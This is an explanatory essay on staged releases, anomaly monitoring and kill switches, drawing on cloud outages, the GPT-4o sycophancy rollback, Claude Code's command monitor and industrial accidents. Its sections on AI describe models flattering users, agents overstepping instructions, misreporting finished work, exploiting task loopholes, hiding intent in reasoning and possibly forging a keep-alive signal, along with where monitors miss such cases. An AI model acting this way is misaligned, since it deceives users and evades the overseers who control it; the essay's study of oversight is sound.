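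For the services that manage those machines, Gandalf raised 39 alarms over more than 1,200 regional rollouts. Two alarms were false, and Gandalf missed two real faults, so it caught 37 of the 39 real faults, or about 95 percent. The paper reports 99.8 percent, which is probably the share of all rollouts in which Gandalf missed nothing. One missed fault left incomplete logs, and the other produced only generic time-out errors.

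Staff could overrule the system, and in one case they did. Gandalf stopped an update in the first trial regions because of errors in a different component. The team responsible said from experience that the errors were unrelated to its update, and the release manager let it continue. Gandalf stopped the update again for the same reason in the next trial environment, before it reached full production. This time the team investigated and found that its update was causing the errors.

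Gandalf also relied on the knowledge of engineers, who could give more weight to errors that usually meant a real bug and less to those that were mostly noise. In a test on rollouts from early 2019, recall fell by 73 percent when the researchers removed the weights set for new kinds of error. So a staged rollout can catch a fault that nobody predicted, but only if someone has worked out which symptoms matter.

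Gandalf's own developers reported these figures, and Azure had three other layers of protection, so the figures do not show what staging achieves alone. The kinds of fault Gandalf caught are stronger evidence for staging. The most common were conflicts between new software and older equipment, and between components that depended on each other. Earlier tests had missed these conflicts because the tests used the latest hardware and software. Staging did not slow Microsoft down. Gandalf replaced much of the emailing and manual approval, and the time needed to update all of Azure fell by more than half.

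### Data that skipped the stages

Three large outages in 2024 and 2025 began at companies that already released their software in stages. Each outage came from a change to data or configuration, which spread almost at once.

CrowdStrike sells a security program, called a sensor, that runs on its customers' computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company released each new version of the sensor first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike also sent out frequent updates that specified which attack patterns the sensor should look for. It classed these as configuration data and did not release them in the same stages. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed Windows computers that had received it. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many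 computers needed repair by hand, and it took until 29 July for about 99 percent of sensors to be back online.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a fault that had been in the sensor since February. A new feature expected 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. Four earlier updates worked because they accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to read it. The July update required a specific value, so the sensor tried to read past the end of its list and crashed the computer. The success of the earlier updates was no evidence about the faulty part, because none of them had used it.

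Google's outage on 12 June 2025 followed a similar course. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page by Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's full report. In late May, Google had added a feature to Service Control, the system that checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. The new code went out region by region without trouble, but it would not run until a new kind of policy arrived. The first such policy came two weeks later and contained blank fields. Google's database copied it worldwide within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region.

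Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had disabled the faulty code everywhere within 40 minutes, using a switch built for that purpose. The largest regions took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google (2025) promised to stop such data from spreading globally without protection, testing and monitoring. The full report added that data should spread in steps even where the business needs it everywhere almost at once.

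Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had staged the change that brought down much of its network on 18 November 2025. As Cloudflare (2025) describes, engineers were gradually changing the permissions on a database that produced a file every five minutes to help Cloudflare's machines recognise automated visitors. The change duplicated some entries in the file, which normally had about 60, and pushed it past the machines' limit of 200. Although the database change was gradual, the oversized file went to every machine within minutes, and the software that handled traffic failed.

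The gradual change even made the diagnosis harder. Only the updated parts of the database produced bad files, so at first good and bad files alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to fail at the same time. They needed about three hours from the first errors to get a good file onto the network. Cloudflare was updating the database in stages, but it had not limited how many machines received the resulting files.

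All three companies had reasons for speed, since attackers change their methods quickly and a customer's quota has to be the same everywhere. But these faults caused crashes almost as soon as a machine used the new data, so testing it on a few machines for a few minutes would probably have exposed each of them. A good rule is to stage anything that can change what a machine does, whether it is code or data.

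At CrowdStrike and Google, the faulty code had also passed through its stages without ever running. However long a stage lasts, it can't reveal a fault in code that never runs, so only actions that use the new code count towards the 3*N* in the exposure formula.

The controls that make a release gradual can also fail. Google uses feature flags, settings that turn a feature on for some users or regions before others. According to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025), a configuration change in May 2025 disabled one of these flags by mistake, causing problems that lasted almost nine hours. Teams that stage their rollouts should therefore also stage changes to the controls.

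Like other incident records, these outages are a biased sample, so nobody should use them to estimate how often staging prevents an outage.

AI services can have the same weak point. In February 2026 a configuration change to one safety filter caused almost two hours of errors across all the Gemini models that Google offered through its cloud service. All the models depended on that filter, so staging each model separately would not have helped. Google Cloud (2026) said it would add mandatory checks to its rollout process.

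### A trial that measured the wrong thing

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that had done well in a small trial. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests before the release generally looked good. A small number of users tried the new version, and their ratings, preferences and usage suggested they liked it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response.

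The full rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as OpenAI wanted. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

People tend to like flattery, so a trial that measures what they like is a poor way to detect it. The trial was also not independent of the training, because the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal and the trial judged the result by the same kind of rating. Training may have pushed the model towards flattery, which the trial then counted as success. This is a common-cause failure, and a second trial with the same measure would have repeated it.

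A trial of an AI model therefore needs at least one measure that was not used in training. The expert testers provided one, although they could not say exactly what was wrong. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over such doubts, even when the metrics are good. A slower rollout might also have helped, because the problem became clear within days. But fewer people would have complained, so OpenAI might have taken longer to notice the problem.

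### What a first group reveals about an agent

An AI agent's behavior depends on the task, its tools and the files it reads, so releasing a change to a small first group of users reveals mainly how the agent handles common tasks. Suppose one task in 1,000 involves a payment, and the agent mishandles one payment in 100. The fault then appears on average once in 100,000 tasks, and a first group running 10,000 tasks a day would need about 300,000 tasks, or a month, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

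About 300 payment tasks would give the same chance. A company can therefore save a lot of time by choosing part of the first group by type of task, and it can set a low spending limit for the agent. Choosing by type works only for types of task that somebody has thought of, so the company still needs a random sample for the rest. It should also count tasks instead of actions. An agent that misunderstands its instructions may repeat the same mistake hundreds of times within one task, so 1,000 actions from ten tasks may provide little more evidence than ten trials.

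Early users may differ from later ones. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned an optional early trial, but volunteers are likely to be more experienced than most users. The same problem arises when a company gives selected organisations early access to a frontier model (one of the most capable available). Security specialists may find flaws that ordinary users would miss, but they probably won't ask the model for personal advice, such as whether to leave a marriage. OpenAI also noted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. An early trial can't show how people will use a model a year later, so monitoring has to continue after the full release.

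A small group also limits how many agents can cause harm, but not how much harm each can do. A single agent with the wrong permissions can delete a company's main database. Expanding an agent's permissions in stages limits this harm better than expanding its users in stages. The agent could start with permission only to read files, then be allowed to make changes that staff can roll back, and last, if ever, to take irreversible actions. Even then, a small trial won't show how behaviour spreads when many agents work together, which a later section covers.

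### Whether internal use is a stage

Companies often try a new product on their own staff first. This is a low-risk first stage for CrowdStrike's sensor, because a fault crashes only the company's own computers. But internal use of an AI model can be more dangerous than customer use, because staff may let the model edit the code that trains and monitors later models.

According to a document summarised by Fudan University, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into the internal repositories of its developer, Anthropic, as of May 2026, up from single digits before early 2025. If a new model took over that work on its first day, most of the company's new code would be exposed to its faults before any customer had used the model. This first group of users would be small, but a fault could do nearly as much damage as in a full release, and withdrawing the model would not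 remove the code it had already written.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a measure that addresses part of this problem. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which is work on making future models more capable. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports this wait and a separate delay to the next model's pretraining, the long first phase of training. Amodei says that delay is meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident prompted it (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The pretraining delay gives staff time to prepare, but it is not a stage, because there is no new model to observe yet.

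The 14-day wait can reveal faults only if staff use the model during it. If the model handles 10,000 other tasks a day, it will complete 140,000, enough for a 95 percent chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in about 47,000 tasks. Two weeks would also have been long enough to reveal the slow crashes that Gandalf caught after one to three days.

Even two weeks of heavy use may not reveal faults that appear only in capabilities research, because the model will not do any until the fifteenth day. Anthropic could reduce this risk by first giving the new model a small share of the research tasks, under restricted permissions, and comparing its work with the older model's before giving it the rest.

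## Noticing trouble that no alarm was written for

Once everyone has a new release, staff can no longer compare it with a group on the old version, so they need another way to notice trouble. Most alarms detect one known fault, such as a full disk or an expired certificate, and staff must rely on anomaly monitoring to catch the rest.

### What to watch

One method is to monitor effects that matter regardless of their cause. An online shop might track failed payments, complaints, spending, the files each account opens and the data leaving its network. A burst of failed payments needs attention whether a bug, a cut cable or a thief caused it. As in a staged rollout, this works only for effects that somebody has thought to measure.

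Software can also learn from past records what is normal and flag departures from it, as Gandalf did at Microsoft with 30 days of error counts. It can track thousands of measures this way, including some no designer would have picked. But most unusual events are harmless, and a sale, a public holiday or one large new customer can look like a fault. If a fault was already present in the records, the software will learn it as normal.

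Techniques that learn what is normal also miss some anomalies. According to *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026), methods based on counts detect when an event becomes unusually frequent but miss a single odd event, such as one change to a setting that nobody normally touches. Techniques built to find single odd events miss changes in frequency, so a company that wants to catch both has to run both kinds of detector and deal with the false alarms from each. Some systems also give no reason for an alert, so an engineer has to investigate from scratch.

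### Setting the alarm

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical alarm at Microsoft. A monitor tracks one service's calls to others and reports a severe incident if more than 4 percent have failed over the past 60 minutes. A lower threshold or a shorter period would catch trouble sooner but cause more false alarms. The alarm includes a count of each type of error and a link to a troubleshooting guide. In this example, the errors quickly showed that an application's secret keys had expired.

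The designer of such an alarm must choose what to measure, where to set the threshold, whom to alert and what that person must do. The last choice is hardest for an unanticipated failure, because no guide describes the failure. A guide can still specify a safe first step, such as pausing the rollout or suspending an agent's access, and authorize the person on duty to take it. Otherwise an alarm may achieve nothing. In June 2026, for example, alerts went unheeded the month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (discussed in a later section).

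Measuring more things makes the threshold harder to set. Suppose a company checks 1,000 measures every minute, or 1.44 million readings a day, and raises an alarm whenever a reading is more than three standard deviations from that measure's average. If the readings follow a bell curve, about 0.27 percent will be that far out by chance, causing almost 3,900 false alarms a day. Requiring several extreme readings in a row would remove most of these but delay the real alarms.

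### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Even a very accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose a company's AI agents complete a million sessions, ten of which are bad, and a monitor catches 99 percent of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the good ones. It will catch about ten bad sessions and flag about 1,000 good ones, so only about 1 percent of its alarms will be true.

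The table compares ways to change this. The figures for the higher threshold are illustrative, since the trade-off between misses and false alarms depends on the monitor.

| Arrangement | Bad sessions caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Higher threshold (catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.01%) | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| Two independent monitors, alarm only if both flag the session | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |
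| Two monitors, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 9.8 | 500 | 2% |

A second check is extremely valuable if it is independent of the first, but much less so if it makes the same mistakes. Two AI models that read the same log may well find the same harmless session suspicious. A model that reads the agent's commands and a program that measures outgoing network traffic are less likely to make the same mistakes. The company could also raise an alarm if either check flags a session. It would then miss almost nothing that either could detect, but would have about 2,000 false alarms.

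A monitor can be useful even if 99 percent of its alarms are false. Staff who review all 1,010 flagged sessions will find nearly every bad one while reading only a thousandth of all sessions. At five minutes each, the review takes about 84 hours, which may be worthwhile if a bad session could empty a bank account. The more serious problem is that the monitor's 99 percent catch rate comes from tests on known kinds of bad session and may not hold for other kinds.

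### How cloud incidents come to light

*Detection Is Better Than Cure* (Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues, 2023) examined incidents at 306 Microsoft services in 2022 and found that monitors, rather than people, reported 96.7 percent of them. This figure probably overstates how well monitors detect trouble, because at some services they raised many low-priority incidents that no engineer investigated.

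Incidents that customers reported took about 10.7 times as long to detect as those that monitors reported, and 3.75 times as long to bring under control. Some of that gap may be because the faults customers reported were inherently harder to detect.

Ganatra and colleagues also looked at 579 repairs that engineers made to monitoring after an incident. In 40 percent of cases, the data was available but nobody had set an alarm on it. In another 18 percent, the data was missing or unsuitable. About 27 percent of the incidents behind these repairs led to outages. In many of those outages, a monitor had reported a milder incident beforehand, but the engineer on call had no guide to what the alert meant and did not act.

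When engineers added a missing alarm, 45 percent of the new alarms watched for one narrow situation in one service. Only 29 percent were general health checks, such as whether the service was available and how fast it responded. Engineers often wrote alarms for the specific failure that had just surprised them, which is sensible if that failure may recur but does little to catch a different one.

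*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh et al., 2022) examines 152 severe incidents in Microsoft Teams, and Satarin (2023) presents the figures in a talk of the same name. Detection worked in 52 percent of the incidents, and in 12 percent it was unclear whether it had worked. Most of the remaining cases involved a faulty monitor, no monitor or missing data, and in about 5 percent monitoring could not have detected the problem. Code bugs and failures in other services took longest to detect. Because the sample includes only severe incidents, it probably makes monitoring look worse than it is.

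Monitoring has worked less well for AI services than for other cloud services. Chen and colleagues found that people rather than monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between 2020 and early 2024, against 13.7 percent in other cloud services. Of the incidents that monitors reported, 11.0 percent were false alarms, against 3.8 percent in other services. (The comparable share in the example above was 99 percent, because bad sessions were so rare.) Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other software, so the gap may have narrowed since.

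Evidence from outside Microsoft is more limited. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that no alert fired in 19 of 36 public AI incidents, and that those 19 were discovered through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. Its sample includes only incidents with documented harm, so it probably has the same bias.

### When the monitor sees a healthy system

In a gray failure, a system is failing its users while its monitors report that it is healthy. A server might answer a monitor's "are you there?" message every ten seconds while failing a third of its customers' requests. In *Gray Failure* (2024), a talk about Microsoft's Azure cloud, Li and Huang argue that subtle faults like this tend to cause the major breakdowns in cloud systems. A large cloud has plenty of spare machines, but it can replace a broken one only if something detects that it is broken.

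AI services are prone to gray failure because a model can return a bad answer without producing an error. For example, a faulty processor can make a model write gibberish. In 14.5 percent of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues examined in depth, the model ran normally but its output was poor or a content filter malfunctioned. Users were often the ones who reported such problems.

The usual remedy is to send the service a realistic user request every minute and check the answer. This tests only the requests that somebody chose. Users' complaints and repeated attempts at the same task reveal more problems, but they arrive later.

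Operators at Three Mile Island faced a similar problem in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open and was draining cooling water from the reactor. A light on the control panel indicated that the power holding the valve open had gone off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only the signal sent to the valve, and they needed to know its actual position. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

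The operators also had too many alarms. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that more than 100 went off in the first few minutes, and that the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The panel had hundreds of alarms, and some key indicators were out of the operators' sight. Instruments showed the pressure and temperature of the cooling water, but none showed directly that, at that combination, the water was turning to steam.

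Such a flood is a different problem from false alarms, because every alarm in it may be correct. One fault can trigger alarms in everything that depends on the faulty part. Software can group related alarms and put the most serious effects at the top. Hiding the rest is risky, though, because anyone who writes a rule about which alarms are unimportant is assuming they know which failures will occur. The commission also blamed poor training and confusing procedures, so a better alarm panel alone might not have prevented the accident.

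### A monitoring tool that caused an outage

A monitor uses the system it watches, so it can break that system. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's services, including ChatGPT, failed after engineers deployed a new program to collect measurements from the clusters, or large groups of machines, that run them. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, the program made every machine send demanding requests to its cluster's control plane, the software that administers the machines. Each request took more work to process in a larger cluster. In the largest clusters, thousands of machines sent these requests at once, and the control plane failed under the load.

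OpenAI had tested the program the day before, but on a cluster too small to show the problem. Engineers had checked how much memory and processing the program used, but not how much load it put on the control plane. Services needed the control plane to look up one another's addresses, but they could use stored copies of those addresses for up to 20 minutes, which hid the damage while the rollout continued.

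OpenAI's alarms went off at 3:13 pm, three minutes before customers noticed anything, and engineers had identified the cause by 3:16. But the rollout continued until 3:20. If the alarm had paused it automatically, any clusters that had not yet received the program might have avoided the failure. Engineers then found that they needed the overloaded control plane to remove the program. Full recovery took until 7:38, so the early alarm saved little time. OpenAI promised to release such changes in stages and to monitor the clusters themselves as well as the services. Anyone who adds a monitor should test it at full scale and limit how much load it can create.

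### Monitoring what agents do

A monitor can examine an AI agent's actions, such as its commands, payments and changes to files. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and the monitor can read that too.

It is hard to learn what is normal for an agent because two correct attempts at the same task can look quite different. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) found that standard anomaly detection methods were ineffective on agents' sequences of actions, and proposed a model designed for such sequences. Omissions are especially hard to notice. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that many detectors look for runs with an unusual structure, such as an agent repeating itself in a loop. A run in which the agent skips a necessary check still looks ordinary. The paper's detector compares each step with a reference built only from successful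 runs.

The same paper cites a study by Advani of agents that appeared to succeed but had failed. Advani tried five AI models as judges, each with five sets of instructions. No combination scored above 0.65 on AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one. Guessing would score 0.5.

AI judges do better at spotting dangerous commands. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its user to approve most commands, and users approved 93 percent of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that can review commands instead. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve something dangerous. A quick check errs on the side of blocking. If it blocks a command, the same model considers the command again, reasoning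 before it decides.

Anthropic tested the monitor on 10,000 real commands from its employees' work and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The second check reduced the false alarm rate from 8.5 to 0.4 percent, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 to 17 percent. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

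A false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent means 4,000 wrongly blocked commands in every million harmless ones, far too many for people to review. Instead, each refusal goes back to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the task. A person has to intervene only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Handling most refusals automatically therefore makes a sensitive monitor practical, though it depends on the agent finding a method that is actually safer and not just one that the monitor allows.

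Human reviewers performed much worse in a later experiment. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each worked on a coding task in which one approval request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, while the monitor blocked 89 percent. The testers' refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

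The testers would have added very little as a second check on the monitor. They caught six of the 116 commands it missed, but would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the monitor's. Commands that were hard for the monitor seem to have been hard for the testers too. Anthropic ran this experiment on its own product, and testers may care less about a practice project than about their own code, but the gap is too large for either to explain easily. The decline over a session is also what one would expect from people who approve almost everything.

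### Misbehaviour the monitor was not built for

Training a monitor to recognise one kind of misbehaviour can make it worse at recognising another. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 AI models as monitors on 3,010 examples, half of them misbehaviour. Models that missed less generally raised more false alarms. The researchers then trained a small model on examples of insecure code and other explicit violations in coding tasks. Its miss rate for such violations fell from 59 percent to zero, and its false alarm rate was 3 percent. But it missed 86 percent of the coding cases in which a model exploited a loophole in its task, a kind of misbehaviour it had not been trained on.

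More varied training did not solve the problem. After training on the full set of examples, the model missed 70 percent of unfamiliar loophole cases, up from 49 percent before any training. A version trained on flattery and biased answers missed few cases of any kind, but only because it also flagged between 64 and 93 percent of good behaviour. Yang and colleagues trained small models and tested mostly inexpensive ones, so the best current models may generalise better. Even so, a monitor's score on familiar misbehaviour is poor evidence of how well it will detect unfamiliar misbehaviour.

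Anthropic reports a more encouraging result. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shared a set of artificial attacks that had got past the Claude Code monitor. Anthropic improved the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tried attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved monitor caught about half of the attacks that the old version missed, but missed about 2 percent of those that the old version caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. The new attacks came from the same company and may have resembled the old ones, so this is weaker evidence about failures of a completely different kind.

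*Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that needs no list of misbehaviours. It breaks each agent's run into actions, summarises them without the details of the task, and places similar ones close together on a map. It then highlights actions that are much more common in one group of runs than in others, for example in a new model's runs than in an old model's. A person decides whether those actions matter. This can reveal something that nobody had thought to ask about. But because the tool depends on differences between groups, a fault that every group shares would not stand out.

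### An agent's reasoning and records

An agent's written reasoning can reveal a harmful plan before any action looks suspicious. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes judging whether the reasoning is usable by testing whether a person can follow it and whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed to reach its result. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that even reasoning that passes both tests is useful only if a monitor can detect harmful behaviour from it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites earlier research showing that a model's written reasoning need not reflect how it produced its answer. Innocent-looking reasoning is therefore weak evidence that an agent is behaving well, though a stated plan to do harm is still a good reason to investigate.

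Anthropic regards monitoring an agent's reasoning and monitoring its actions as complementary. A monitor that reads only commands can stop a harmful one even if the reasoning concealed its purpose, and a monitor that reads the reasoning may detect a bad intention behind commands that look harmless. Because these two monitors use different evidence, they are also likely to be more independent than two that read the same log.

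An agent's own records may be unreliable, by mistake or for some other reason. It may report that it finished a task when it did not, or leave an action out of its summary. Monitoring should therefore draw on records that the agent cannot write or change. If a company's agent reports 12 refunds and the bank's records show 15, the company knows something is wrong before anyone has explained the other three.

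## Stopping the system

An alarm limits harm only if something then stops the system. A kill switch can do that before anyone knows what went wrong, but in several well-documented accidents the kill switch failed or made the harm worse.

### The parts of a kill switch

A working kill switch needs four things: a signal that something is wrong, a person or rule that decides to stop, a way to send the stop command that doesn't rely on the system itself, and a safe state to stop in.

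People can see a reason to stop a system and still not stop it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell at the foot of an escalator near Boston in February 2026, with his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then reminded riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Even pilots, who must abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, do so in only about 3 percent of such approaches.

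A method of stopping a system fails if it depends on the part that has broken. OpenAI's engineers had this problem in December 2024, when a program overloaded the control plane they needed to remove that program. A separate emergency login and network would avoid the problem, provided staff use them often enough to know that they work.

The last part, the safe state, is easy to overlook. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The handbrakes were too weak to hold it alone, so the train was safe only while a locomotive kept running to supply the air brakes. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died.

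### Manual, automatic and keep-alive stops

| Kind of stop | What sets it off | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | A person gives a command | Can respond to a situation that no rule describes | People are slow and reluctant |
| Automatic | A measurement crosses a preset limit | Acts within seconds or less | Responds only to what it measures, and can stop the system needlessly |
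| Keep-alive | A regular signal ceases | Also works when power, network or operator fails | Any interruption of the signal stops the system |

A manual stop may come too late for a fast system. The trading firm Knight Capital, discussed in the next section, lost hundreds of millions of dollars in about 45 minutes while its staff looked for the fault. An automatic stop is faster, but one broken sensor can set it off. Many plants therefore use three sensors and stop only if at least two indicate a problem.

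Unlike an ordinary stop command, a keep-alive stop halts the system when it no longer receives permission to run. Perez notes that in a common design for chemical plants, losing power or a signal moves the process towards its safe state. This can help even against an attack. In 2017, investigators found malware built to reprogram the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant, reportedly in Saudi Arabia. They found it because the controllers had gone into their safe state and shut the plant down.

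*What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026) reports that Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests the same idea for AI chips. Each chip would stop unless it received a message every minute. A runaway agent would have to forge this message to keep the chips running, because blocking a stop command would not be enough. But a network fault could halt a whole data centre, so this design makes sense only where stopping is safe. It would also leave the agent up to a minute to act before the chips stopped.

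### How often a switch fails when needed

Because an idle kill switch can break unnoticed, its reliability depends on how often staff test it. Suppose hidden faults occur at a rate of λ per year, and staff test the switch every τ years and repair any fault at once. Just after a test, the chance that the switch is broken is zero. It rises to about λτ just before the next test, so the average chance that the switch will fail when needed is about

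λτ / 2.

If λ is 0.02, or one fault in 50 years, a switch tested yearly has a 1 percent chance of failure. Testing it monthly lowers the chance to less than 0.1 percent, while testing it once in ten years raises it to about 10 percent. (The exact figure is 9.4 percent. The formula is an approximation that works best when λτ is small.)

The formula assumes that the test reveals every fault. If yearly tests miss one fault in ten, the missed faults accumulate. Over ten years, they add an average of 1 percentage point to the chance of failure, nearly doubling it. A test that sends the stop command without checking that everything has stopped is likely to miss faults. The formula also leaves out design faults, which are present from the first day.

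### Why a second switch helps less than it should

If two switches each fail 1 percent of the time, independently of each other, both will fail 0.01 percent of the time. Now suppose that 10 percent of each switch's failures come from causes that disable both, such as a shared power supply or the same careless technician. Those causes disable both switches 0.1 percent of the time. Adding the independent failures brings the total to about 0.11 percent, roughly ten times the rate if all failures were independent.

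A third switch with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared 0.1 percent would remain. Cutting the shared causes from 10 percent to 1 percent of failures would reduce the total for two switches to about 0.02 percent. Even a single switch tested monthly, at 0.08 percent, would do slightly better than the original pair tested yearly.

The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that backups can add risk as well as fail to remove it. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, gives three reasons:

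- An added part can itself cause an accident. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate installed as a safety measure broke loose, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown.
- People who share a duty may each leave it to the others.
- People who feel protected may take more risks. Managers launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 partly because they trusted a backup seal.

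Sagan was writing about guards at nuclear sites, where each extra guard is also another person who might help a thief. Similarly, each extra person or program that can stop a system might do so by mistake or on an attacker's behalf. Sagan's argument is based on cases and reasoning, so it doesn't show how often backups do more harm than good, but it gives designers a reason to ask what new failures a backup makes possible.

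### Salem, Chernobyl and Deepwater Horizon

The Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey had a keep-alive design with a backup. Electric power held the control rods above the reactor core, and the supply ran through two circuit breakers in series. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, opening either breaker cut the power and dropped the rods, which shut the reactor down.

On 22 February 1983, water levels in the steam generators fell rapidly during a start-up. The protection system signalled both breakers to open, but neither did. Operators who had seen the falling levels shut the reactor down by hand three seconds later, according to the NRC. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* recounts that they did not realise the automatic shutdown had failed, although the plant's instruments and computer data showed it. They restarted the reactor, and three days later both breakers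 failed again. This time the operators shut it down by hand about 30 seconds after the signal.

NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failure to excessive wear from improper maintenance. In each breaker, the part that should have released it when the voltage dropped had jammed, and a keep-alive design fails if that part cannot move. The manual command worked because it used separate relays in the same breakers. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* notes that the regulator and the manufacturer had already received reports of one breaker in a pair failing. Those failures were early evidence of a weakness both breakers shared, but the second breaker had prevented any harm.

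The regulator fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine until then. Houston's *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1* records the owners' proposal to test the release coils every 31 days. The plant also added a second automatic way to open the breakers. A task force recommended adding a different kind of shutdown system to reactors of this make. At a review meeting recorded by the NRC, W. Kerr asked how that would solve a problem of poor maintenance and management. A different mechanism would help if a latch jammed, but staff who neglected the first system might also neglect the new one.

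The shutdown command at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 at first increased the reactor's power. The control rods slowed the reaction by absorbing neutrons, but each had a graphite section below it, and most of the rods were almost fully out of the core. When an operator pressed the emergency button, the graphite moved down ahead of the rods and pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there sped up. Power surged within seconds, and the reactor exploded before the rods were fully inserted, which would have taken about 18 seconds.

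The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers reported in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) that engineers had seen this effect at a Lithuanian plant in 1983, but the designers had not corrected it. The effect was dangerous only when nearly all the rods were out, so frequent tests in normal operation would not have helped. A stop therefore needs testing in the abnormal conditions where someone is likely to use it.

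The emergency stop on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had several weaknesses. A blowout preventer on the seabed had blades to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. When the well blew out on 20 April 2010, the crew's emergency command did not get through, probably because the explosions had damaged the cables. A keep-alive system was supposed to close the blades if the rig's power, communication and hydraulic pressure were all lost. Either of its two control units could do this alone.

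The US Chemical Safety Board (2014), in *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well*, found wiring faults in both of the blowout preventer's control units. One fault had drained a battery and disabled the first unit. The second unit probably worked only because a battery failure cancelled out its wiring fault. But the pipe had buckled and lay off-centre, so the preventer's blades could not cut it cleanly, and oil and gas flowed for 87 days. An earlier investigation for the US government concluded that the blades had closed two days after the blowout, but it also found the pipe off-centre. The preventer might therefore have failed even with perfect maintenance.

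### Stock market circuit breakers

Since the crash of October 1987, many stock exchanges have adopted circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. In the United States, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 index halts trading for 15 minutes. A 13 percent fall halts it again, and a 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. Whatever caused the fall, the pause gives people time to find errors and buyers time to return.

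Even a very short halt can work. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Trading in the main stock index futures contract paused automatically for five seconds when the price was near its lowest point, and the price steadied when trading resumed. But the pause covered only that contract, and many individual shares kept falling.

The studies disagree about longer halts. *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (Lauterbach and Ben-Zion, 1993) found that halts in Tel Aviv during the 1987 crash reduced the initial losses but made no difference in the long run. In March 2020 the American rules halted trading on four days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, though its members were partly judging their own rules.

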